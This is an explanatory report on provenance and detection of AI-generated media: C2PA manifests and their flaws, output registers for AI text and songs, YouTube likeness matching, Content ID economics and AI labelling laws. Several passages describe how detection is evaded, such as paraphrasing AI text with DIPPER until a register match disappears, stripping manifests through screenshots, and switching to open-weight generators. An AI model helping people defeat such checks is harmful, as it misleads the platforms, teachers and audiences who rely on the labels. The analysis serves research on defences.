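If the photographer later adds a picture of the sky to her flood scene, a compatible editing program signs a new manifest and keeps the old ones as a history of the ingredients. The original pictures usually aren't in the finished file, so anyone checking it later can't recompute their hashes and has to rely on the editing program's record that the earlier manifests were valid when it opened the pictures, according to C2PA's guide for newcomers.

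### What a valid signature proves

A manifest that passes every check shows that somebody or something with access to a particular private key signed the claim, and that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since. The signer is usually a camera or a program, not a person. Its signature attests only to the assertions that the manifest lists as the signer's own, though the manifest can also include assertions that the signer gathered.

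Signed assertions may still be false, and a camera can faithfully record a staged event. The signature also doesn't protect everything in the file from changes. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the GPS location outside the protected part of the file, which the standard allows so that people can remove their location for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a photograph, and an approved validator displayed the false one without detecting the change.

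Someone could also replace the timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They could then give a genuine photograph of an old flood a newer date.

A signer can also mislead people by omitting information. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 AI images and added a watermark identifying each as synthetic. They then signed the images with manifests that described only an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for declaring AI origin, as the standard permits. Each image passed the signature check as an edited picture, while the watermark check identified it as AI-generated.

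The researchers signed with a certificate they made themselves, so a validator that enforced C2PA's trust list should have rejected the signer. But a program on the list could produce a similar record while working correctly. If someone opens an AI image that has lost its metadata, crops it and saves it, the program can sign an accurate record of the crop with no information about where the image came from.

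Nemecek and colleagues propose checking the manifest and the watermark together and flagging any contradiction. Their method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including ones they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The watermark held 256 bits, and the detector required 192 of them (75%) to match. An unmarked image would match about 128 by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so accidental matches were extremely unlikely. But every test image came from the same 500 AI pictures, and the researchers did not test attempts to remove the watermark. An attacker who removed it would leave a valid manifest and no watermark, the same combination expected from an ordinary photograph.

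### How a file loses its record

A screenshot creates a new file containing only what was on the screen, so it lacks the manifest. Converting or compressing a picture changes its data, so the old hash no longer matches even if the manifest survives. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that the download button on OpenAI's video service Sora kept the signed metadata, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a video without it.

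Social media platforms can preserve a file's manifest or discard it. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) describes a test of what they do. Reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI as the issuer and disclosed the use of generative AI, and posted it to eight major platforms with the default settings.

All eight platforms removed the manifest, and none let users see what had been in it. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real. Its notice said "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared only when a viewer opened the description. Google, Meta and Microsoft together own at least four of the big social platforms, and all three sit on C2PA's steering committee.

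One clip can't show how often a platform fails, but the Post had chosen an easy case, because nobody had tried to hide where the video came from and the manifest was intact when it reached each platform.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test in the same period. It made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, just under a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of the AI images. A second audit in 2026 used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

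These audits checked for labels, not whether the manifest survived. A platform can read a manifest, use it to choose a label and then discard it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind the standard, told Indicator that many platforms do read the data but sometimes use it only internally. The generators were also partly at fault. During the second audit, Indicator noticed that Meta did not seem to attach signed metadata to images from its own AI website.

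Platforms may soon handle signed metadata better. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to retain it where technically feasible and let users inspect it, according to Young and colleagues. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta announced in December 2026 that it would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content. But a platform can retain a manifest only if it is still attached when the file arrives, and an uploader who wants to avoid a label can upload a screenshot, which lacks the original's manifest.

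### The camera that signed an AI image

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture taken with an uncertified camera. The weakness was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines several frames into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) noted that Nikon had called the feature a beta version.

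Horshack then generated an AI image of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format, and grafted it onto a file from a second Z6 III that had no signing function. He used the multiple exposure mode again, and his certified camera signed the result with its own private key, so he didn't have to steal the key or break the cryptography. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

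Nikon confirmed a technical problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It stopped issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing photographs as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Later that month, Nikon emailed users to say that it was invalidating every certificate issued since the launch. It also told them that the credentials on their existing photographs were no longer valid "and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

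Honest photographers therefore lost their proof too. Under C2PA, a signature can stay valid after its certificate is revoked if a trusted timestamp shows that the file was signed before the revocation. That would help if a thief stole a key on a known date. But the Z6 III apparently had its flaw from the first day of the service, so Nikon had no earlier, safe photographs to keep valid.

The pug did better than it should have. Validators could check whether Nikon had revoked a certificate, but PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed. Golaszewski and colleagues found that, months after the revocation, an Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (They date the revocation to November 2025, but Horshack's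 forced checks were already failing in September.)

The standard makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because asking an online service about a certificate can reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend making the checks compulsory. They would prefer to let validators download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but the standard forbids it. A year after the launch, Nikon's service was still switched off, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

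Signatures can also fail without any attack. An image that the Arizona Secretary of State's office signed in a trial passed validation in January 2025. A year later the unchanged file failed, partly because of expired certificates. Such failures matter for election records, some of which American law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

### Who is allowed to sign?

Content ID had a similar problem with MediaMuv, which gained access by lying about what it owned. C2PA has a programme that approves signing products, validators and certificate authorities. Golaszewski and colleagues say the programme relies largely on companies' own reports, without testing the product or reading its source code. Testing the unusual modes of Nikon's camera could have found its flaw, though a source code review might not have.

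One false reference file in Content ID can produce claims on thousands of other people's videos, while a false signature affects only the file that carries it. But revoking certificates can also harm innocent people. When Nikon revoked its certificates, photographers who had done nothing wrong lost credentials they relied on, whereas uploaders harmed by a bad reference file get their videos back when YouTube removes it.

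Young and colleagues argue that where a file is signed matters a great deal. An AI company can generate and sign an image on its own well-protected servers, but the owner of a personal computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the assertions. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key but is much worse at stopping an unauthorised program from using it. Most cameras sign offline, and Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline device can't support a high-confidence result.

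They recommend signing inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware, but warn that the data reaching the enclave must also be trustworthy, which was Nikon's problem. From version 2.3, C2PA's certificates can record how secure the signing device is, so a validator could treat a cheap camera's signature with more caution than a data centre's. The coalition has not yet decided how to explain these security levels to the public.

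### Recovering a lost record

C2PA deals with stripping by keeping a copy of the manifest online and giving the file a second link to it. An AI company can watermark a picture with an identification number and store the manifest under that number. If a platform removes the embedded manifest, a checker reads the watermark and looks up the stored copy. The link can also be a fingerprint, as with Adobe's Firefly images.

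Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Twenty gave high confidence, and each of those fits one of the first two rows below.

| What the checker finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, and its hash matches | This is the content that the signer signed |
| A watermark leading to a stored manifest whose hash matches | The same |
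| A watermark leading to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match | The file may come from the signed one, but someone has changed it or copied the watermark |
| A fingerprint resembling one in the database | The two files may be related, and a person should compare them |
| None of these | The origin is unknown |

The second row applies only if the picture is unchanged. If a platform deletes the manifest but leaves the picture data alone, the watermark can restore everything. If the platform compresses the picture or somebody takes a screenshot, the hash no longer matches and the result drops to the third row. Young and colleagues advise against showing the weaker results to the general public, who might trust them too much, but would let forensic investigators see them.

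Each link also gives an attacker a new target. Someone who can copy a watermark from an AI image onto a real photograph can make the checker retrieve the AI image's manifest. The mismatched hash would expose the trick, but a checker that checks only the watermark might call the photograph synthetic.

An attacker can craft a picture whose fingerprint matches that of a signed picture, so that the signed picture's history is attached to the fake. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints unsuitable for high-confidence results, partly because of attacks like this and partly because storing and reviewing fingerprints is expensive. Attackers can also target any online store of manifests. Young and colleagues give the example of an attacker who overloads a validation service just before a disinformation campaign, when people most need it.

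### Making a real photograph look artificial

The recovery link matters most when an attacker makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that it looks artificial. Suppose the edit changes only a small patch of sky above the flooded street. Young and colleagues want validators to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so that a viewer can see that the flood was not edited.

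If a platform strips the manifest, that explanation is gone, and the AI tool's watermark may be the only record left. The recovered manifest could clear the photograph, but if the platform has also compressed the image, the hash won't match, and Young and colleagues' advice would keep the explanation from the public. Their caution protects people from forged histories but also hides some true ones. In this case, it would probably be better to show the recovered thumbnail with a plain warning that the file has changed.

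In a cruder version of the attack, the attacker leaves the original photograph unaltered, uses an image generator to make a close imitation, and then publicises the correct finding that the imitation is AI-made. People who don't compare the two pictures carefully may conclude that the original was fake. A detector doesn't prevent this, because its result for the imitation is correct. A signature on the original would help, if the photographer had made one.

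### Signing as a service to honest people

The standard's supporters mainly reply that signed metadata serves people who want to prove where their work came from, and that catching people who want to hide it is somebody else's job. The coalition's examples include a photojournalist sending pictures to an editor and a human rights worker who has filmed police violence. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lets photographers show that a still picture came from a camera. It also records whether the subject was three-dimensional, to catch anyone who photographs a screen.

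Stripping is less of a problem when the person who made a file can supply the signed original. A photographer can send it straight to a newspaper, which can check it before it passes through any social media platform. Rights holders in Content ID have a similar advantage, because they supply their own reference files and don't need the uploader's help. A musician accused of using AI might also benefit if her recording software had signed each take. The signature would be better evidence than a long career, though the software would give the same signature to an AI-made vocal fed into it.

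False signing is a problem even for newspapers and courts, which have the most to gain from reliable signatures. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the C2PA standard for journalism or legal evidence until it improves. Version 2.3, released in early 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released that April, addressed none of the rest. A newspaper could reduce the risk by using a validator that checks whether a certificate has been revoked and by saving a dated copy of each file when it arrives. A later change to the timestamp or an expired certificate would then matter less.

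People may also start to distrust files that lack a signature. Young and colleagues expect this scepticism to grow as signing becomes common, even though C2PA says that nobody should distrust a file just because it has no manifest, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes that missing credentials leave the origin unresolved. The people most likely to suffer would be witnesses who film an atrocity on an old phone, or whose signed video reaches the public only after a platform has removed the manifest.

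## Would matching against a register of AI outputs work better?

An evader can attack a watermark or a manifest because both travel with the file. With an output register, there is nothing in the file to remove, because the AI company keeps fingerprints of everything its system has generated.

A register supplies the reference file that detectors lack, so a match points to one stored, dated output, whereas a detector produces only a score. A musician accused of using AI could listen to the song she had supposedly taken. If she could show that her recording was older than the entry, the match would prove nothing against her. An evader gains nothing by discarding a song and generating another on the same system, because the company registers the new one too.

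### Searching 15 million stored answers

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested a register of AI-generated text. They built DIPPER, a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs while roughly keeping their meaning. Such rewriting weakens watermarks, but a search for texts with the same meaning should still find the original.

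In their design, the company turns each answer its model gives into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning. To check a suspect text, it computes a vector *y′* for that text and compares it with every stored vector *yᵢ*:

score = the largest value of (*y′* · *yᵢ*) ÷ (|*y′*| |*yᵢ*|)

The score measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and an exact copy scores 1. The company flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

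The researchers also tried BM25, an older search-engine formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight, and it worked better than the vectors. They used DIPPER's heaviest setting to rewrite long answers from GPT2-XL, a small model, and allowed false positives on 1% of human texts. The green-word watermark survived in 55.8% of the rewritten answers. When the researchers searched 3,000 stored answers for matches, the vector search caught 87.7% of the rewritten answers and BM25 caught 97.8%.

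They then searched larger stores, each holding 15 million AI-written passages. With the same limit on false positives, BM25 found 97.3% of rewritten passages in the style of books, down from 98.3% with a million stored passages, and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, down from 90.0%. Encyclopedia entries probably resemble one another more than passages from novels do, so similar passages build up faster as the store grows. BM25 caught fewer than a quarter of rewritten passages when it had only 20 tokens to search with, and needed about 50 to work well.

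Fifteen million answers is a small store for a popular chatbot. Krishna and colleagues estimated that 5 million queries a day would produce almost two billion entries in a year. If 1% of human texts falsely match something in a store of 15 million entries, the average chance of a false match with any particular entry is about one in 1.5 billion. At the same threshold, each human text would produce about 1.2 false matches on average against a year's entries. To prevent this, the company would have to require a closer resemblance, and it would then miss more rewritten texts.

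The risk varies widely around that average. A pupil answering a common exam question would face a higher risk than a novelist, since thousands of people may have put the same question to the chatbot. The researchers are more optimistic about large stores, because long texts can differ in more ways and better search methods than BM25 exist. They also suggest that a teacher search only the answers generated while an assignment was open. Two weeks of queries would produce about 70 million entries, and at the same threshold about 5% of human essays would still match one.

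### Rewriting until the match disappears

DIPPER rewrote each text only once. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who can query a detector may keep rewriting until the text passes, as Sadasivan and others had shown for other detectors. They consider a register safer because only the company holds the database. The company can limit queries, restrict access to verified users such as teachers, and watch for someone submitting one version after another.

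Those measures protect less than they seem to, because the evader already has the original answer, which is the only entry that matters. They can compare each rewrite with it on their own computer, using BM25 or a public vector program, and stop when little resemblance remains. They wouldn't know the company's exact threshold, but they could leave a wide margin. A similar approach worked against copyright matching, when audio disturbances designed to fool an imitation of Shazam also fooled Content ID.

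A user could also ask for an essay in French and translate it into English with another company's program. A search for shared words would find almost no overlap with the stored French version, though a vector designed for several languages might still match the two.

As with watermarks, a student who needs only a good grade can rewrite more freely than a propagandist whose particular story has to survive.

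*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), a report on a competition to detect AI-written text, still describes the stored-output search as a possible effective defence, but it cites earlier research for this and doesn't test the search against newer rewriting models. The 97.3% and 80.4% figures therefore show only how well a register could work against a single pass by a 2023 program, and people trying to avoid detection now have better rewriting programs.

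### Registers of AI-generated songs

Music suits a register well because companies such as Audible Magic already fingerprint songs and supply the results to platforms. On 29 April 2025, the music generator Udio announced that it would register every song with Audible Magic as it was created. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*, streaming services and distributors could then recognise Udio's songs and apply the appropriate licensing rules. Audible Magic (2025) said the database would come "directly from the first-party source", so nobody would have to guess which generator had made a song.

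The companies promised to introduce the system "over the coming months". They gave no error rate or firm launch date, so it is hard to say how much of Udio's output the register covered in 2026.

Udio settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal on 29 October 2025 and agreed to build a subscription service trained on licensed music, according to Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Users of that service can't download their songs or release them elsewhere. If the restriction works, a register is mainly useful for songs that people downloaded earlier or record as the new service plays them.

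Suno, a larger target for the record companies' complaints, has moved more slowly. It announced its own partnership with Audible Magic in October 2024. Suno lets users build new songs from recordings they upload, and Audible Magic checks those uploads for other people's music (Suno, 2024). The partnership doesn't include registering the songs Suno generates.

Suno was still developing its own fingerprinting in June 2026, according to the newsletter AI Musicpreneur (2026). Two months later, its chief executive announced plans for watermarks, fingerprints and download limits in Shulman (2026), *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*. Gizmodo's *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs* connects the plans with royalty fraud, such as that of a North Carolina man who used hundreds of thousands of AI songs and billions of fake plays to collect more than $8 million. By December,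 Suno's songs carried a signed C2PA certificate, which 松尾 (2026) opened with a homemade detection tool in *Sunoで作った曲に付く「AI生成証明書」を開けて試してみた*. An uploader can strip that certificate, so Suno would still need a register to recognise the song afterwards.

A music register would have the same weaknesses as the fingerprints it uses, including trouble with large changes of pitch and speed. The company could reduce these weaknesses over time by computing improved fingerprints for old songs, but only if it kept the audio as well as the fingerprints.

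### Matching a face or a voice

YouTube modeled its likeness detection tool on Content ID, with a person's face as the reference. The tool looks for videos in which AI appears to have generated or altered an enrolled person's face.

YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to creators in its Partner Program, then extended it to a pilot group of officials, journalists and political candidates (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*). In April 2026, it opened the tool to celebrities, including those without a channel (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). A month later, Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported that almost any user aged 18 or over would soon be able to enrol.

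To enrol, a creator submits a government identity document and a short video of her face. YouTube uses the video to verify her identity and as a reference for matching, and adds images of her from her channel. The software then searches each new upload once. It has to scan every face it finds, including children's, but YouTube says it immediately discards the data for people who haven't enrolled. A search limited to new uploads would presumably miss a fake uploaded before she enrolled, whereas Content ID scans older videos for newly registered songs.

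A match doesn't establish that AI made the video. YouTube warns that the tool may also show a creator real footage, such as a clip from her own video on somebody else's channel. She can archive the match and leave the video up, file a copyright request if the clip is hers, or ask YouTube to remove it for violating its privacy rules. YouTube then decides, considering whether the video is parody or satire. This protects uploaders better than Content ID, which can apply a claim automatically and lets the claimant judge the first dispute. The identity check also makes it harder for a company like MediaMuv to claim thousands of other people's faces than it was to claim their songs.

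Voice came later to YouTube's likeness detection. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an extra layer to make the matching more accurate, while *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) described it that autumn as still to come. On 4 December, YouTube began introducing a separate tool that looks for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing. The artist can ask for a matching video's removal or leave it up, according to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026).

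Unlike most AI registers, likeness detection has people who want to supply the reference. Singers, for example, don't want strangers to release songs in their voices. But the tool can help only when AI imitates a particular person, which excludes songs in invented voices.

### What a register with 80% coverage would catch

Suppose registered generators make 80% of the AI songs that reach a platform, and matching catches 95% of those. The share it catches is

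0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76,

so it misses 24% before anybody tries to evade it. Out of 1,000 AI songs, 200 come from generators with no register, and the software fails to recognise another 40. Perfect matching would recover only those 40. As with independent labels' songs in Content ID, most of the misses come from references that nobody supplied.

Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 songs come from people who want to hide that they used AI. At first, they use the same mix of generators as everyone else. When they learn about the register, they all switch to generators that don't take part in it.

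| Songs | Total | From registered generators | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people with nothing to hide | 900 | 720 | 684 |
| From evaders, before they switch | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| From evaders, after they switch | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The platform's catch rate falls from 76% to zero among the people it most wanted to catch, but only to 68.4% overall. A platform that tested its register on a random sample of AI songs would therefore barely notice the problem.

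The complete switch is an assumption based on uploaders' incentives, not on measured behavior. But platforms and distributors are giving uploaders more reasons to switch. Wieduwilt (2026), in *Believe, TuneCore, and Spotify crack down on unlicensed AI music in 2026*, reports that TuneCore and its parent company automatically block songs made with unlicensed generators. According to Diab, YouTube announced in December that it was excluding fully AI-made songs from its subscription payouts. A register would make both rules easier to enforce, which would make unregistered generators more attractive.

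The obvious way to avoid the register is to use an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers without any company seeing the output. The user might have to accept poorer sound or pay for a computer that can run the model. That could put off a musician who wants real fans, but probably not someone committing royalty fraud, which is one of the main abuses Suno wants to stop.

The same evasion works for text, but there is also an easier one. A student can take an answer from a registered chatbot and have an open-weight model rewrite it. The chatbot's company holds the original but has no record of the rewrite. DIPPER, which Krishna and colleagues released publicly, was a model of this kind.

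### Storage, privacy and planted entries

Storage is probably the easiest requirement to meet. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing the text from ChatGPT's two billion monthly visits, at 500 tokens each, would take about 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. Searching a month's answers would take about 130 seconds on a laptop, and a company could split the work across its servers. Usage has grown since, but even a hundred times as much text would be a small burden for a company that can afford to generate it.

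Songs take more space, even if the register stores only fingerprints, which are much smaller than audio. If a generator made 10 million songs a day and each fingerprint took 50 kilobytes, the register would grow by 500 gigabytes a day, or about 180 terabytes a year. The company could save space by registering only the songs that users download, but somebody could then keep a song out of the register by playing it aloud and recording it instead of downloading it.

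Privacy is a harder problem. BM25, the search method that worked best on text, needs the actual words of every answer, including those about a user's illness or divorce. Storing vectors instead reveals less to a casual reader, but vector search found only 75.4% of GPT2-XL's most heavily rewritten answers, compared with 95.2% for BM25, in a test with 9,000 answers pooled from three models. Any store this large is also worth stealing. Gizmodo reports that Suno faces a proposed class action over a breach that allegedly exposed the personal information of more than 55 million users.

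Even without a breach, the checking service can leak information. An employer who suspected an employee was planning to leave could submit a likely resignation letter and see whether a chatbot had written one like it. This is another reason Krishna and colleagues want to restrict access to trusted users, who would get only a yes or no. Those limits would also prevent an accused student or musician from checking the evidence, unless the company let them see the matching entry, which might contain somebody else's private work.

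A register can also contain human work, because language models sometimes repeat famous texts from their training data. The researchers give the Gettysburg Address as an example. If a model had repeated it, a simple register would match the speech and label it AI-written. The researchers suggest searching the training data as well, so that a text found in both places doesn't count as AI-made.

That remedy wouldn't protect new work that someone enters into the system. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in her own essay, the corrected version enters the register, and her original will match it. A malicious user could do the same with a rival's article. Krishna and colleagues recommend storing prompts together with answers, to catch people who generate a long text in small pieces. Storing prompts would make the problem worse, because the register would then contain anything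 a person pasted into the chatbot.

Musicians face a similar risk from generators that accept recordings. Somebody could upload an independent singer's song to Suno and ask for a light reworking, and a register of Suno's outputs might then match her original. Suno's check on uploads should stop this for songs in Audible Magic's database, but it can't recognise recordings that aren't there. If she had released the song before the register entry appeared, the dates would show that her version came first. An unreleased demo would be much harder to defend, so Suno should also record whether a user supplied the source material.

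### Who would want to register AI songs?

A record label registers its songs because every unregistered song can cost it money. The maker of an AI song usually has a reason to keep it out of a register of AI outputs, since a distributor can block a song listed there or a platform can withhold payment. The maker may well want to give YouTube a reference file to collect revenue from copies, but would then present the song as their own property and have no reason to mention the AI system.

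The company that runs the generator has reasons both to keep a register and to avoid one. It pays for the register while platforms get most of the benefit, and customers who dislike being traceable can move to a competitor. But it may need the goodwill of the companies suing it. Udio announced its register while the record labels' lawsuit was still going on, and Suno was facing several legal disputes when it announced its fingerprinting plans. Registration can also help a licensed generator keep its songs acceptable to distributors. Even so, Gizmodo reports that Suno's CEO, Mikey Shulman, wants to let artists and platforms decide whether to disclose the use of AI.

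Krishna and colleagues expected governments to provide some of the missing motivation by requiring AI companies to make their output detectable. A law could make a company like Suno keep a register and let platforms search it. Such a law would be far harder to enforce against someone running an open-weight model at home.

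## Why do platforms keep enforcing copyright, and will they do the same for AI labels?

YouTube has run Content ID for nineteen years, even though no law required the company to build it, evaders can beat it and fraudsters can exploit it. The system has lasted because copyright owners and YouTube both earn money from its matches, which also gives owners less reason to sue. AI labelling began instead with laws in the European Union, California and China that require AI companies to mark their output, but a platform usually earns nothing by labelling an AI-made video.

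### Less than a dollar a claim

By December 2024, YouTube had paid rights holders more than $12 billion in advertising revenue from Content ID claims, according to TorrentFreak. Two years earlier the total was more than $9 billion, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. Rights holders therefore received roughly $3 billion in 2023 and 2024, when Content ID processed about 4.2 billion claims:

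$3 billion ÷ 4.2 billion ≈ $0.71 per claim

This is a rough average. Google rounds both totals down, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 48 to 95 cents, and some of the money came from claims made in earlier years. But the average helps explain how the system behaves, because at $20 an hour, 71 cents pays for about two minutes of a reviewer's time. Automatic matching is profitable at 71 cents a claim, but checking who owns each song would often cost more than the claim brings in.

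YouTube keeps part of the advertising revenue too. Its terms with Content ID partners are private, but if it kept the 45% it normally keeps from advertisements on creators' longer videos, its share would have been about $9.8 billion by the end of 2024. The music industry has also come to depend on this income. In 2021, YouTube reported paying the industry more than $4 billion since March 2020. Over 30% of that, at least $1.2 billion, came from videos uploaded by users, which record companies might otherwise have tried to remove.

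Evasion does limited damage to such a system, because each match earns money even if other uploads escape. If a tenth of the copies of a song get past Content ID, the record label loses only about a tenth of its possible income from them.

Paying owners instead of blocking videos also gives uploaders less reason to evade. Rights holders again chose to monetise over 90% of claims in 2024. The person with the holiday video could disguise the song by speeding it up, but that would spoil her video, and she would gain nothing if her channel is too small to qualify for advertising revenue.

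### Pirated films that stayed online

Blocking matters much more to a studio with a film in cinemas, and Content ID's record is worse in such cases. In July 2025 the New York Times reported research by Adalytics, a company that analyses where advertisements appear. Adalytics had identified more than 9,000 alleged copyright violations on YouTube. According to TechSpot, they included full-length films still showing in cinemas, Netflix exclusives, episodes of *Family Guy* and live college football. Together they had more than 250 million views, an average of about 28,000 per video.

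YouTube asked for examples and received 200, most of them full-length films. It would not say how many of the films their owners had allowed to stay up and how many they had ordered taken down. Its spokesman, Malon, argued that calling the videos illicit without knowing the owners' choices "misunderstands how the media landscape on YouTube works today", according to the Times report as reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star. He accepted that mistakes happen, but dismissed the research as an attempt to win customers for Adalytics. According to another reprint, in the Oman Observer, he also wouldn't say whether YouTube had profited from ads on films that Content ID missed.

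According to Dexerto's *YouTube is making billions showing ads on pirated versions of hit shows*, YouTube responded that Content ID had flagged the infringing videos, and that it closes channels that repeatedly upload other people's work and credits advertisers whose ads ran on them. The article also reports that Adalytics found some of the accounts had received YouTube's Creator Awards, which mark a channel's growth.

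Malon's point about owners' choices is a good one for old television episodes, since a studio may want the advertising revenue, but it is much less convincing for a film still in cinemas. The major studios didn't answer the reporters' questions, so the number of real failures among the 9,000 videos is unknown. The 9,000 also isn't a miss rate, because Adalytics could count only the videos it found.

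However many pirated films Content ID misses, a studio that finds one can have it removed and still collect revenue from its other matches. Leaving Content ID over the missed films would only make the studio worse off.

### Why platforms fear owners more than uploaders

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives platforms a safe harbour. A platform doesn't owe damages for what its users upload if it promptly removes infringing material it knows about, closes the accounts of repeat infringers and meets a few other conditions.

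Losing the safe harbour could ruin a platform. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. Viacom's 2007 lawsuit concerned almost 160,000 clips. If each had come from a different work, the maximum award would have been $24 billion, and the ordinary minimum of $750 a work would have come to $120 million. Many clips must have come from the same programmes, so the real exposure was smaller, but it was still hard for a young company to ignore.

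A federal judge ruled for YouTube in Viacom's copyright suit in 2010 and again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014. Viacom had not sought damages for the period after early 2008, when Content ID was in operation. YouTube may not have needed Content ID to win in court, but the system seems to be why Viacom did not contest later uploads.

The same Act does much less for uploaders. Section 512(f) makes a person liable for damages if they knowingly and materially misrepresent that something infringes copyright. The leading case began in 2007, when Universal had YouTube remove a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a removal notice, but that an owner who honestly believes the use is unlawful isn't liable, even if the belief is unreasonable. An uploader who receives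 a wrong notice therefore has to prove what the sender believed, usually to recover a small loss.

Section 512(f) applies to notices and counter-notices under the Act. Rights holders make Content ID claims under YouTube's own rules, so an uploader who loses advertising revenue to a false claim may not be able to sue under it.

European law puts more pressure on platforms. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a large platform is itself liable when users upload protected works without permission. To avoid liability, it must make best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. After a valid complaint, it must take the work down and try to stop it from reappearing. The directive doesn't mention fingerprinting, but a platform with millions of uploads has few other ways to keep these works out.

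Article 17 also protects lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism, review, parody and pastiche. Platforms must offer a quick complaint procedure with human review, and countries must provide a way to settle disputes outside court. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the article against a challenge from Poland in 2022, but only on the understanding that a filter must be able to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. German law applies this requirement using numerical limits. If an upload combines other material with up to 15 seconds of a song or film, and less than half of the work, the platform must generally presume that the use is lawful and keep the upload online while the owner complains.

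A matching system can count 15 seconds. It can't recognise a parody, which is why the European rules still need human reviewers.

### Three sets of AI labelling rules

The table compares the main duties as of December 2026. In California, the duties on platforms begin in January 2027.

| Question | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark AI output? | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Makers of publicly available systems that generate images, audio or video | AI services, with a hidden label and often a visible one |
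| Who must detect or display the mark? | Professional users must disclose deepfakes and some text; the AI Act gives platforms no such duty | Large platforms must detect and display standard provenance data | Platforms must check metadata and label confirmed, possible and suspected AI content |
| How robust must it be? | Robust as far as technically feasible, considering cost and the state of the art | Permanent or extremely hard to remove, where technically feasible | Metadata is compulsory; watermarks are only encouraged |
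| Is removal punished? | The AI Act has no general ban | Platforms must not knowingly strip marks; there is no ban for ordinary users | Malicious removal, alteration, concealment and forgery are banned, as are tools for them |
| What can a wrongly labelled person do? | Complain to the platform if it also restricts the content | The Act gives them no right to sue | Rely on a ban on harmful mislabelling, but without a dedicated appeal |

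#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act also covers companies outside Europe that put a system on the European market.

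The duty began on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended rule. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Article 50 received no other extension. Every covered generator on the European market should therefore now mark its output.

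People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties don't apply to a private person who posts a deepfake for fun, but the company whose system made the deepfake must still mark it.

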